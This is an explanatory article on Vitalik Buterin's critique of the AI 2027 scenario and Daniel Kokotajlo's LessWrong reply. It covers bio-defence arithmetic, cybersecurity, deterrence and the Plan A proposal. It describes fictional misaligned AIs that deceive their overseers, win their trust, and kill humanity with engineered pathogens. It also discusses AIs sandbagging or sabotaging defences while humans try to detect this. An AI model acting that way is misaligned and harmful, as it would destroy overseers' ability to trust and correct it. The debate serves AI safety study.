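# Kokotajlo's July 2025 reply to Vitalik Buterin's critique of AI 2027

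## What did Buterin say was wrong with the ending of AI 2027?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how companies might build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) and what might happen afterwards. It has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of humans keeps control of the technology. In the "race" ending, humans lose control and an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had turned out mostly right. The group called *AI 2027* its best guess and asked readers to argue with it.

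Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* (2025) on 10 July 2025. In it, he applies d/acc, a programme he has promoted since *My techno-optimism* (2023), to the race ending. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The programme aims to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of technologies that harm them, and to prefer tools that spread power over tools that concentrate it. In *d/acc* (2025), a progress report from January of that year, Buterin sorted the defensive work into four fields: physical protection, biology, computer security and information.

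### The race ending

In the story, OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those its developers intended. Safety researchers find worrying but circumstantial evidence of this. DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to carry on. The misaligned AI then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests.

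Agent-5 is superintelligent, and the people around it come to trust it. During 2028 it advises politicians, manages new zones full of robot factories and moves into the American military, while DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, does much the same in China. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. This successor embodies a bargain between the two misaligned AIs and has no rival, but humans believe it will look after both nations.

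Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, lets them infect nearly everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

### The charge

Most critics of AI 2027 had disputed its dates. Buterin also has slower timelines, and notes that the length of task an AI can finish alone had been doubling about every seven months, which if it continued would reach the length of a whole human career only in the mid-2030s. But he sets aside that debate and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default, saying only that his arguments get stronger the more time there is. For the sake of argument, he accepts nearly everything in the scenario up to the point where the AI kills humanity.

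Buterin objects that AI 2027 gives the leading AI godlike economic and destructive power within a few years, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was in 2025. Yet the scenario's infographic shows cancer and ageing cured, and mind uploading available, by 2029. He argues that if biology has come that far, it is odd for people to be as helpless against a germ as they are now. He admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to roll out quickly today, but the scenario is set in a world with much more advanced technology.

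Whether this amounts to a contradiction depends on who controls the new medicine. A cure for ageing in the hands of Consensus-1 does not obviously help anyone resist Consensus-1, and Kokotajlo's answer would rest on that point. Buterin's argument assumes there is a capable party outside the AI's control that wants people to live. He is most open about this assumption when he writes about speed, arguing that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

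### Disease

Buterin starts with technologies that people were already developing in 2025. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light clean the air. Passive tests could detect an infection within hours, and sequencing machines could pick up unknown viruses in the environment. PCR tests cannot do that because they detect only known genetic sequences. He also lists ways of strengthening the immune system, which he expects to be safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines were.

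He then offers a rough calculation. Suppose cleaner air cuts transmission 4-fold, early warning and quarantine cut it another 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways cuts it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin rounds this to a reduction of "perhaps 10-20x" and says it would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

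He is dividing the basic reproduction number, R0, which Guerra, Bolotin and colleagues define in *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017) as the average number of people whom a typical case infects when nobody is immune. That is a reasonable measure for an engineered germ, to which nobody would have immunity. A disease can spread only if R0 is above 1, a standard threshold that also appears in *Mathematical analysis of a measles transmission dynamics model in Bangladesh*. The usual textbook range for measles is 12 to 18. The table divides that range, and two values outside it, by 10 and by 18.

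| R0 before | After a 10-fold cut | After an 18-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 147 | 14.7 | 8.2 |

The claim about measles is therefore true at the top of Buterin's range and false at the bottom. An 18-fold cut brings every value in the textbook range below 1 except 18, which falls to exactly 1. With a 10-fold cut, measles keeps spreading at every value in that range.

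The textbook range of 12 to 18 is uncertain. Guerra and colleagues collected 58 estimates from 18 studies and found that they varied more widely than that. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, fitted a single transmission model to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries. Three quarters of their estimates were below 12, which supports Buterin's argument, and surveys from after 2000 gave typical values around 5. But 21 of the 172 (12.2%) were above 18, so an 18-fold cut would not have stopped measles in those places. The highest estimate, 147, is an outlier with a wide margin of error, and the very high values came from surveys done before vaccination, but it does show how much the reproduction number depends on local conditions.

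Multiplying the three factors is also valid only under conditions that Buterin mostly leaves unstated. One is near-universal adoption. If only 90% of transmission happens in places with clean air, the 4-fold cut shrinks to about 3.1-fold, the combined reduction falls from 18-fold to about 14-fold, and measles with an R0 of 18 spreads again. If clean air covers only half of transmission, the combined reduction is about 7-fold, and measles spreads even with an R0 of 12. Gaps in coverage matter more than the quality of the filters. In *d/acc* Buterin had imagined a pandemic that fizzles out although only about 60% of people follow the basic rules on masks and staying at home, but that scenario was set in 2042, and heavy air filtering had already prevented much of the transmission.

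The other condition is that each measure removes the same fraction of infections whatever the others are doing, which is doubtful. People who learn they are infected and stay home will mostly infect the people they live with, at close range, where a building's ventilation probably helps least. The essay gives no source for any of the three factors, so 18 is best read as an illustration of how modest measures combine.

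R0 measures only onward spread and doesn't count the people the attacker infects directly. If all precautions together bring the number down to some R below 1, each person infected at the start leads to about 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting that person. At R = 0.67, that is about three. This is far better than an epidemic that runs through the entire population. But an AI with factories and drones on every continent could infect a very large number of people directly, and the precautions would then only stop that number from growing much. An engineered germ could also be more contagious than measles.

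Buterin's second argument about disease does not depend on the arithmetic and seems stronger. The attack in the race ending works only if the germs go unnoticed until the spray arrives. Widespread sequencing would not cure anyone, but it would make the germs hard to hide. He thinks it would also expose a plan that used several germs and chemicals that are harmless until combined.

Buterin then goes "full science fiction", as he puts it, and imagines microscopic filters inside the nose and lungs, an automatic pipeline from the discovery of a pathogen to instructions for tuning the immune system against it, and robot bodies for uploaded minds with a backup on Mars. He says it would be implausible not to have, by mid-2030, a wearable device that prints and injects protection against arbitrary infections and poisons. He grants that none of this covers mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life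 (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which existing immune systems might fail to recognise). But he argues that neither could deliver the sudden, clean victory in the story, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them with similar means.

### Three preconditions

Filters and sensors are no use if the AI can switch them off or talk people out of installing them. Buterin accepts this, and lists three things that must hold if the defences are to protect more than a small community of hobbyists:

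- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin says local control of security "could go both ways". Some police forces today answer to a national command and others to a town. Governments might all lazily depend on one contractor such as Palantir, or they might choose locally developed, open-source systems. He doesn't predict which will happen, but says people need to make the right choice. They make the wrong one in the race ending, where both the American and Chinese armed forces have let the AIs in by 2029. He spends more effort on hacking and manipulation, which pessimists tend to treat as lost causes.

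### Hacking

Buterin believes that cybersecurity will strongly favour defence in the long run, whereas many security professionals believe that software will always have holes and that defenders can at best patch quickly. He expects protection to take fewer resources than attack once both sides have the same technology. Developers see their code before any attacker does, so if good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, they can run it automatically on each change and fix what it finds before release. They can also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and isolate programs from one another so that a flaw in one does not expose the whole machine.

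Buterin expects some bugs to survive because it is sometimes hard to work out what people want the software to do, and checking the code cannot settle that. He also expects bugs to survive in programs where security is not critical, because companies will keep spending their gains on more features. He argues that neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". Factories would also need to verify critical hardware components as they make them.

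Buterin's evidence for the trend is thin. He plots bugs per thousand lines of code over time, using figures from a survey he had OpenAI's Deep Research tool write. An AI-written survey can mix studies that count bugs differently, and this one describes code written with top-quality security techniques, which most code is not. A falling rate also does not mean fewer bugs if the amount of code grows, as Buterin himself expects. If the rate drops tenfold while the amount of code grows tenfold, an attacker has as many bugs to exploit as before. The argument about who sees the code first does not depend on the trend, so it is a better basis for the case.

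Buterin also argues that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot produce code free of such flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This argument works only if some of those copies are writing code for the defenders, and in the story the misaligned AI already handles OpenBrain's own cybersecurity in 2027. Buterin concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs in the short term, so his argument depends on how soon others get one.

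Some later expert opinion partly agrees with Buterin. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities, Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) rejected the idea that autonomous hacking gives attackers a permanent advantage. It predicted that AI would find, verify and patch some flaws automatically, with more mixed results for others, which is well short of developers catching every flaw before release.

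### Manipulation

The remaining worry is that an AI could persuade enough people that defences are unnecessary, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. Buterin takes some hope from the internet's move away from a few giant platforms, because a fragmented public is harder to persuade all at once. His main proposal is a personal AI that runs on the user's device, is loyal to that user, and would flag deceptive claims and tactics as they appear. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone, as an early and modest version.

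Buterin asks readers to picture a superintelligent persuader facing a person helped by a slightly less superintelligent analyst. The analyst does not have to be as capable as the persuader, because noticing a trick is presumably easier than inventing one, and the analyst only has to warn its user. An analyst a little weaker than the persuader might catch most tricks, while a far weaker one might catch none, and Buterin does not estimate how large a gap would be tolerable.

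He knows that getting such a tool to everyone within a few years would be very hard. But the decisive choices in the scenario all fall within about one election cycle, and relatively few people make them: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others inside certain companies. Giving the tool to that group may be enough, and in his experience many of them already consult several AIs before making decisions.

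In the race ending, Agent-5 wins trust through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and above all by giving better advice than anyone else can. It does not rely on hypnotic persuasion, which the AI Futures Project says it chose not to depict. A helper that spots scams and false rumours would therefore have little to flag. It would have to notice which arguments Agent-5 plays down, then convince an official to distrust the most useful adviser they have ever had. That is harder than checking messages, though a capable and loyal analyst might still do it.

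### Deterrence

Buterin says a biological war with a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for humanity whatever people did, except perhaps uploading themselves into robots. But he argues that defences can be worth building even though they would not win the war, because they may deter the AI from starting it. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it may prefer not to attack if the attack would probably fail even in part.

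AI 2027 gives some support to the idea that AIs can be deterred, because its AIs respond to risk. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because humans might still be able to shut it down. Consensus-1 later delays its betrayal to be certain of success. But these AIs gather more power while they wait. Deterrence would then delay a takeover, and the delay would favour the defenders only if their protection improved faster than the AI's position. Buterin's preconditions would have to hold throughout.

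### What he wanted done

If the defences could work, policy can raise or lower the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else. Buterin still wants to delay superintelligence, and favours doing so through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. In *d/acc* he had gone further and suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He also supports alignment research and rules that make AI companies more transparent.

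Buterin disagrees with many people in AI safety about concentrating power. If safety depends on others being able to keep up, then it becomes riskier to oppose openly released models or to help one American company race ahead of China. He worries most about the plan to build one AI powerful enough to dominate everything else and trust that it is aligned, because nobody could resist it if it weren't. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He still held this view in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he argued that month, in an essay responding to Scott Alexander, against a plan for one supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead.

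### The form of Kokotajlo's reply

On 11 July 2025, Kokotajlo copied Buterin's text to the forum LessWrong, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), so that he could "mark it up with comments". In most comments he quotes a sentence or paragraph and responds in a few lines. He agrees with several of the passages he quotes. Other researchers joined in, and he gives some of his fullest explanations in his exchanges with them.

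Kokotajlo also asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario, a request he posted on X as well. He suggested a page on defensive technologies that people could start work on at once, a page on the point where events begin to diverge from AI 2027, and one to three pages on what follows, up to about 2035. The last part would have to explain either how the misaligned AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent fail to take over even though corporate and political leaders trust them, or why those leaders never come to trust them. The AI Futures Project published no separate reply on its blog, and its *Sitemap* for 2025 lists two posts on the rival view that AI is a "normal technology" but none on Buterin's essay.

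## Which points did Kokotajlo concede, and which did he leave unanswered?

Kokotajlo fully or partly accepted several of Buterin's points. Some of them are important, but none made him expect humans to win in the race ending.

### More time

Buterin had written that his arguments get stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. Kokotajlo agreed, writing that with longer timelines "there's more room for defensive tech to be developed and deployed". In another comment, he said that he and his co-authors didn't expect things to go quite as fast as in the scenario, and that he felt bad for not saying so more often. When a reader pointed out that they had named it AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered that one colleague had told him to call it AI 2028 and that he should have listened.

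The year 2027 was the AI 2027 team's modal year, the single year they thought most likely. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes this from the median, the date by which they see a 50% chance. The most likely year can still have, say, only a 20% chance. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group started its first draft in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by the time they published. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

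| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 or sooner |

The last two rows are approximate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because AI was getting better at programming faster than the group had expected. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again, and a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away. The update put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.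 It also stated that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would lengthen if a government slowed it down.

The extra time for defenders therefore grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is superintelligent by late 2027, so an early-2029 median for a weaker system gives defenders at least one more year. Buterin had longer delays in mind when he wrote that superintelligence in 10 years is less risky than in 3, and in 30 years less risky still. A year might be enough to install a lot of existing kinds of air filters, but it is probably not enough to replace a country's computer hardware.

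People would also have to use the time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. One missing product is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a deadly threat. His other example, Covid, is better evidence. Even that pandemic did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences against the next one.

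### A messier attack

Buterin thought a biological weapon was unlikely to wipe out humanity as cleanly as it does in AI 2027. Kokotajlo said he felt in his gut that whatever really happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and explained that the authors had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. He could imagine "something more like a messy war".

Kokotajlo conceded a plot detail here, but not the outcome. He wrote that once a company and the US government trust a superintelligence that is deceiving them, the situation is "pretty grim", because the AI is both more skilled and in a stronger position. Abram Demski, another commenter, argued that the AI's actual method would probably be better than any plan people can come up with. If that is right, showing that one method would fail is only weak evidence that the AI would fail. But then no specific defence can ever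 count as evidence against the outcome, and the argument depends entirely on how much more capable the AI is than everyone opposing it.

### Countermeasures, up to a point

Kokotajlo made his largest technical concession in reply to Buterin's scenario in which the world's second-strongest AI fits buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He agreed that any particular strategy for taking over by force, such as bioweapons, "could be foiled by careful preparation and deployment of countermeasures", and that this could happen quickly enough. But he said doing so would require a rival company with its own aligned superintelligence, and he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist.

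The word "particular" also limits his concession. Defenders who could stop any one kind of attack, given preparation, may still not be prepared for all of them at once. An attacker can look for a method they have neglected, and Kokotajlo suggested that the stronger AI might find one its rival had not thought of, or sabotage the countermeasures.

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's three preconditions (local control of security, defences that the AI cannot hack all at once, and a public willing to build them) would be enough on "weak definitions of success", meaning that no sudden strike wins everything. But he denied that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed, because it would have a far larger military. He did not discuss whether defences that only prevent a sudden defeat might still deter the AI from attacking at all, which partly determines how much they are worth.

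### Open models

Kokotajlo replied "I agree with this actually" to Buterin's warning against an "open source bad" mentality. He didn't say which models companies should release, or when, so his reply is not an endorsement of releasing the most capable ones. Buterin himself would not call it good to speed up frontier AI just because the people doing so work in the open.

Kokotajlo was more specific a year later, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wanted companies to publish how they train their models, but did not propose that they publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Without the weights, both terrorists and a city that wants an AI to run its defences could use the model only through its owner. Buterin's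 passage was about open-weights models, so the two men agree more about sharing knowledge than about sharing the models themselves.

### Alternatives to a single hegemon

Buterin was particularly worried about the assumption that building a single aligned hegemon, or dominant AI, is "the only path forward", and Kokotajlo replied, "I agree here!" When a reader asked what else could work if attackers have the advantage, Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination to govern and regulate AGI development. He said this would be a hegemon only in about the sense that the UN Security Council is one, "not in the really dangerous sense". He thought it was reasonably likely to work even if offence generally beats defence, which he believes it does for AI in the sense that matters here.

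Like Buterin, Kokotajlo rejects the hegemon, but he does not accept Buterin's reason. Buterin thinks many well-defended parties can be fairly safe from one another, while Kokotajlo thinks they need rules that keep all of them from building something they could not defend against.

Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that the Security Council was a discouraging model. He pointed out that each of its five permanent members has a veto, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the ones racing. Kokotajlo did not reply to Weinberger, but his own later proposal starts with a deal between those two countries.

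That proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published in July 2026. It is another scenario, but this time a recommendation and not a prediction. The two governments agree to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the mechanism:

- The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, which the authors think they could do for 98.5% of them.
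- They move the chips into data centres that each side can audit.
- They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
- They use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment before going further.

The paper calculates that if each side cheats as much as it can, a secret project running on the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This partly answers Buterin's warning that military actors would push to exempt themselves from any hardware treaty, but only if the estimate of hidden chips is about right.

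Plan A also spreads AI across companies in several countries. According to 80,000 Hours, these companies catch up with the leaders because everyone publishes their research and nobody races ahead. Each country regulates its own companies and checks on the others, with no global regulator. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. Plan A's authors put the chance of anything like this happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

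Buterin objected that even AI 2027's happier ending does not explain how humanity stops depending on the alignment of "one single superintelligent mind". Plan A replaces the single mind with many competing ones. But around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making everyday policy. People would still depend on AI being aligned, though they would have had about a decade longer to check that it was.

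### Where Plan A uses d/acc

Asked how Plan A deals with terrorists who have AI, Kokotajlo said, "Our answer is basically defensive accelerationism", by which he meant investing heavily in hardening the world against them. He would also keep model weights private and use models that refuse dangerous requests. He called this perhaps his least satisfying answer, and he ranked the problem last of five.

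Buterin proposed this programme as a defence against the most powerful AI in the world, whereas Kokotajlo uses it against people whose AIs are weaker than the defenders'. He mostly isn't worried about them, because he expects the defenders to win with more funding and better AIs. His exception is biology, where Buterin had argued that defences could achieve a lot. Kokotajlo fears that a single terrorist with a really good pathogen could be very hard or even impossible to deal with. Plan A therefore doesn't rely on defences alone. As Astral Codex Ten explains, it confines AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor closely, so that nobody can secretly turn a technology for curing cancer into a bioweapon or mirror life.

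### Sheep and wolves

Those zones are closer to hunting wolves than to armouring sheep. Buterin's last policy recommendation was that defensive technology should focus less on hunting wolves and more on armouring sheep. Kokotajlo replied in 2025, "This might be the only item on this list that I disagree with."

Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where there is a choice. But he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't feasibly give everyone body armour good enough to make them unkillable. A world so well protected that it needed no police would be better, he said, but it is not available. He wanted to decide case by case, and he thought armour was not the best strategy for superintelligence. There, he thought it mattered most that the most powerful AIs at any given time were aligned, and that it might be acceptable for weaker ones not to be.

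Buterin distrusted top-down defence for two reasons. First, in a world without a hegemon, states that tried to police one another would each look like a threat to the rest. Discussions of catastrophic technologies often assume that only a hegemon with universal surveillance can stop every threat. Second, a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack.

The second reason exposes a weakness in the police comparison. Policing works when the police are stronger than the murderers and mostly honest, but in the race ending the AI that kills people is in effect the chief of police. Kokotajlo's answer is to make sure the chief is honest. That is sound advice, but it leaves people with no fallback if they get it wrong. Buterin wants a fallback, but he has to show that armour can hold against the strongest AI in the world, and complete protection is often impractical, as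 it is with body armour. The two men's positions are closer than their slogans suggest, since Buterin asked only for armour to make up a larger share of defence.

Kokotajlo's remark also suggests that he had no strong objection to the other six items on the list, but it was hedged and made in passing, so it doesn't show that he endorsed each of them. The only other item he commented on directly was open source. Plan A is better evidence of his views on them. It includes a slowdown that relies on controlling hardware, much more transparency in AI companies, a great deal of alignment research and an end to the race with China, all of which fit Buterin's list. The remaining item was support for initiatives such as Public AI, which Buterin hoped would distribute AI widely. Plan A shares that aim but pursues it mainly by letting other companies catch up.

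### What got no direct answer

Kokotajlo did not respond to Buterin's point about declining bug rates or to his claim that cybersecurity ends up favouring the defender. When he discussed the war with Consensus-1, he granted for the sake of argument that France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, but said France would lose anyway. He disagreed with Buterin in general terms, saying that offence beats defence in AI, but gave no argument about software to support this.

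Kokotajlo didn't discuss the 10–20-fold cut in infections either. He may not have needed to, because his main objection is that nobody outside the AIs' control would be building the equipment, and that applies however well the equipment works. A commenter called Viliam came closest to an answer, suggesting that the AI could supply filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to use. The filters would then give no protection against that virus, and a calculation based on natural diseases would overstate how safe people were.

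Kokotajlo's silence on deterrence is more surprising. Buterin had argued that the risk of partial failure would discourage the AI from attacking. When Kokotajlo conceded that a war might be messy, he quoted Buterin's paragraph only up to the colon that introduces this argument. His concession makes partial failure more likely, but he still expects the AI to win, and he doesn't say whether the risk would deter it.

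A simple model helps. Suppose that total control is worth 1 to the AI, defeat is worth 0, and the peace it already enjoys is worth *s*. It wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *c* of what it gains. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

*p* × (1 − *c*) > *s*

The values below are only illustrations.

| Value of peace (*s*) | Share destroyed by war (*c*) | Chance of winning at which attack pays |
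|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Above 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Above 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Above 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Above 25% |

In the third row, the AI stays at peace even if it is certain to win, because it would lose more in the war than it could gain. So deterrence can work even if Kokotajlo is right about who would win, and his concession that the war would be messy helps Buterin's case because it implies greater losses for the AI.

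But the deterrence argument holds only if the AI is already nearly satisfied. An AI that wants the resources of other stars might regard a few years of ruined factories as a trivial loss and sharing the future with humans as a large one. That makes *c* tiny and *s* low, so it would attack even with modest odds of winning. Peace is also worth less to an AI that expects people to discover its real goals and shut it down. Consensus-1 looks hard to deter, since it kills people because they impede its expansion. Even if deterrence did work, people would survive but Consensus-1 would still be in power.

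## Why did Kokotajlo expect the defences to fail anyway?

Kokotajlo accepted that filters, sensors and fast-made medicines could stop a particular attack. He expected them to fail because of who would be making them. He never set the argument out in one place, so the order and the numbering below are not his:

1. By 2028 and 2029, the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, or systems derived from them, produce almost all advanced technology.
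2. Those AIs are misaligned.
3. The companies and governments that use them trust them.
4. So nobody builds the defences that would stop a takeover, or the AIs build them badly, or they are too weak to matter.

AIs can leave out or sabotage a defence only if the people in charge fail to notice or fail to act. Defences can also fail because they are too weak, since a country could build working defences that no AI had sabotaged and still lose to a much larger army.

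### The cures for cancer and ageing

Buterin had called the scenario inconsistent because of its cures for cancer and ageing, but Kokotajlo replied that he saw no contradiction. He wrote that lots of amazing technologies appear in 2028 and 2029, but that almost all the developers are OpenBrain's or DeepCent's AIs, "all working together towards misaligned goals". A patient whom those AIs cure of cancer does not learn how to design the treatment.

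The AIs also have good reason to hand out cures. In the AI Futures Project's story, new medicines arrive every week in 2028, and people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. A cancer drug wins goodwill without hindering an attack, whereas general protection against engineered germs would hinder one.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. American regulators review the new medicines in the story, and a cure for ageing would presumably teach human biologists a lot about the immune system. Kokotajlo did not explain how the AIs would share medical knowledge while withholding knowledge useful for defence. They might not have to withhold all of it, since human researchers would have only a year or two to turn what they learned into working protection for billions of people.

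His answer also requires OpenBrain's American rivals to disappear, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that AI 2027 does not include this in its race ending. He called a merger his "headcanon", a fan's word for something a reader believes about a story although the text does not include it. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs would buy, merge with or crush their competitors. American companies do merge in the slowdown ending, and he supposed the same would happen in the race ending.

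AI 2027 describes only a partial consolidation of computing power. In China, the government has already brought nearly all the country's AI computing power under DeepCent. In the US, the White House draws up a contingency plan in August 2027 to seize trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, but nobody carries out the plan in the race ending. American companies together have 70% of the world's total that August, so OpenBrain's domestic rivals hold 50%, but the story stops following them after that.

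OpenBrain's competitors could plausibly lose without a merger, because the cheap version of Agent-3 that OpenBrain releases in July 2027 is far better than anything they sell. But a company that loses its customers still owns its chips, and its engineers could still build air sensors or a checking tool for officials. Buterin could fairly say that Kokotajlo was defending a slightly different story from the published one he had criticised.

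### The wearable and the personal AI

Kokotajlo said he would expect people to have Buterin's wearable device against infection if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Without one, he said, only OpenBrain's AIs and their derivatives could make the device, and they would sabotage it wherever that helped their plans.

The wearable is an especially bad thing to buy from an enemy, because Consensus-1 would not need to spread germs in secret if people were already wearing injectors it had designed. Independent laboratories could test the device against their own germs to find out if it was generally useless, but those tests would not rule out a hidden instruction that the AI planned to use later.

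The maker of the personal AI poses the same problem. Buterin proposed giving officials an analyser nearly as capable as the persuader. Kokotajlo replied that he was "with you until this point" and asked where such an analyser would come from. In the scenario, OpenBrain has no rival whose AIs are both nearly as capable and trustworthy. DeepCent's might be capable enough, but DeepCent has raced just as hard, so its AIs are misaligned too. American leaders would not trust an analyser from DeepCent anyway, "nor should they", he wrote.

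Kokotajlo also doubted that the defences would be ready in time. He predicted that if Buterin tried to write his own scenario, he would find that nobody could build the analysers until 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever was trying. Academics or small companies might eventually learn to make an aligned human-level AI, but too late, and OpenBrain's AIs could slow them down with regulation and distractions. Kokotajlo added that he hoped he was wrong.

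Buterin had observed that many officials already consult several AIs, but in AI 2027 this protects them less than it appears to. By December 2027, people in government, the media, the military and business choose from a growing menu of software and smaller AIs designed by Agent-5. An official who consulted three of these products could be getting Agent-5's opinion from all of them.

AI 2027 includes something close to Buterin's analyser, and it works up to a point. Agent-3 is weaker than Agent-4 and not fully honest, but it helps expose Agent-4, and the weaker AIs keep flagging some of Agent-4's lies afterwards. Staff write urgent memos, but the company ignores them, as it is already ignoring others. This supports Buterin's view that a checker need not be as capable as the AI it is checking, but it also suggests that an official who has such a checker may still carry on as before.

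### Would anyone notice a missing defence?

Abram Demski made a broader version of the objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that all the defensive technology in this scenario would come from AIs, and that the best AIs belong to one coalition. If any single defence would block a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski thought Buterin's picture needed many more independent centres of power. He doubted that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would be enough, since they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Similar training could well produce similar faults, although that alone would not make the AIs loyal to one another.

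Demski assumed that the AIs could get away with this. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the thread, was less sure. If an AI deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, humans may notice that it missed an insight it could have had. They may then train the behaviour away, and perhaps remove the misalignment as well.

Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff, who do not want to die, could test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence against the AI.

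Kokotajlo thought an AI could quite easily pass over such ideas, and he compared it to OpenAI. Most of the public does not want a few executives and a president to hold unaccountable power through AI. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI could do to prevent that, and he thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was doing none of them. Yet people do not conclude that the company is evil, because they have no strong consensus on what it obviously should be doing. The AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects for show and leave out those that would stop a takeover. Some employees would conclude that the AI was hostile, but they could not persuade enough of the others.

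Lukas Finnveden answered that OpenBrain's staff have much more power over their AI than this comparison suggests. A few non-profits could not change OpenAI's course, he argued, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society together could, and OpenBrain's power over its AIs is more like theirs. Kokotajlo replied, "OK, fair." He wrote that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted Agent-5. He had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, and perhaps a few suspicious junior employees.

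That concession narrows the argument a good deal. Kokotajlo had begun by saying that AIs could easily withhold defences without giving themselves away, but now claims only that they can do so while the people in charge trust them. Davidson also made a concession, saying he thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort and was unsure how much it would help.

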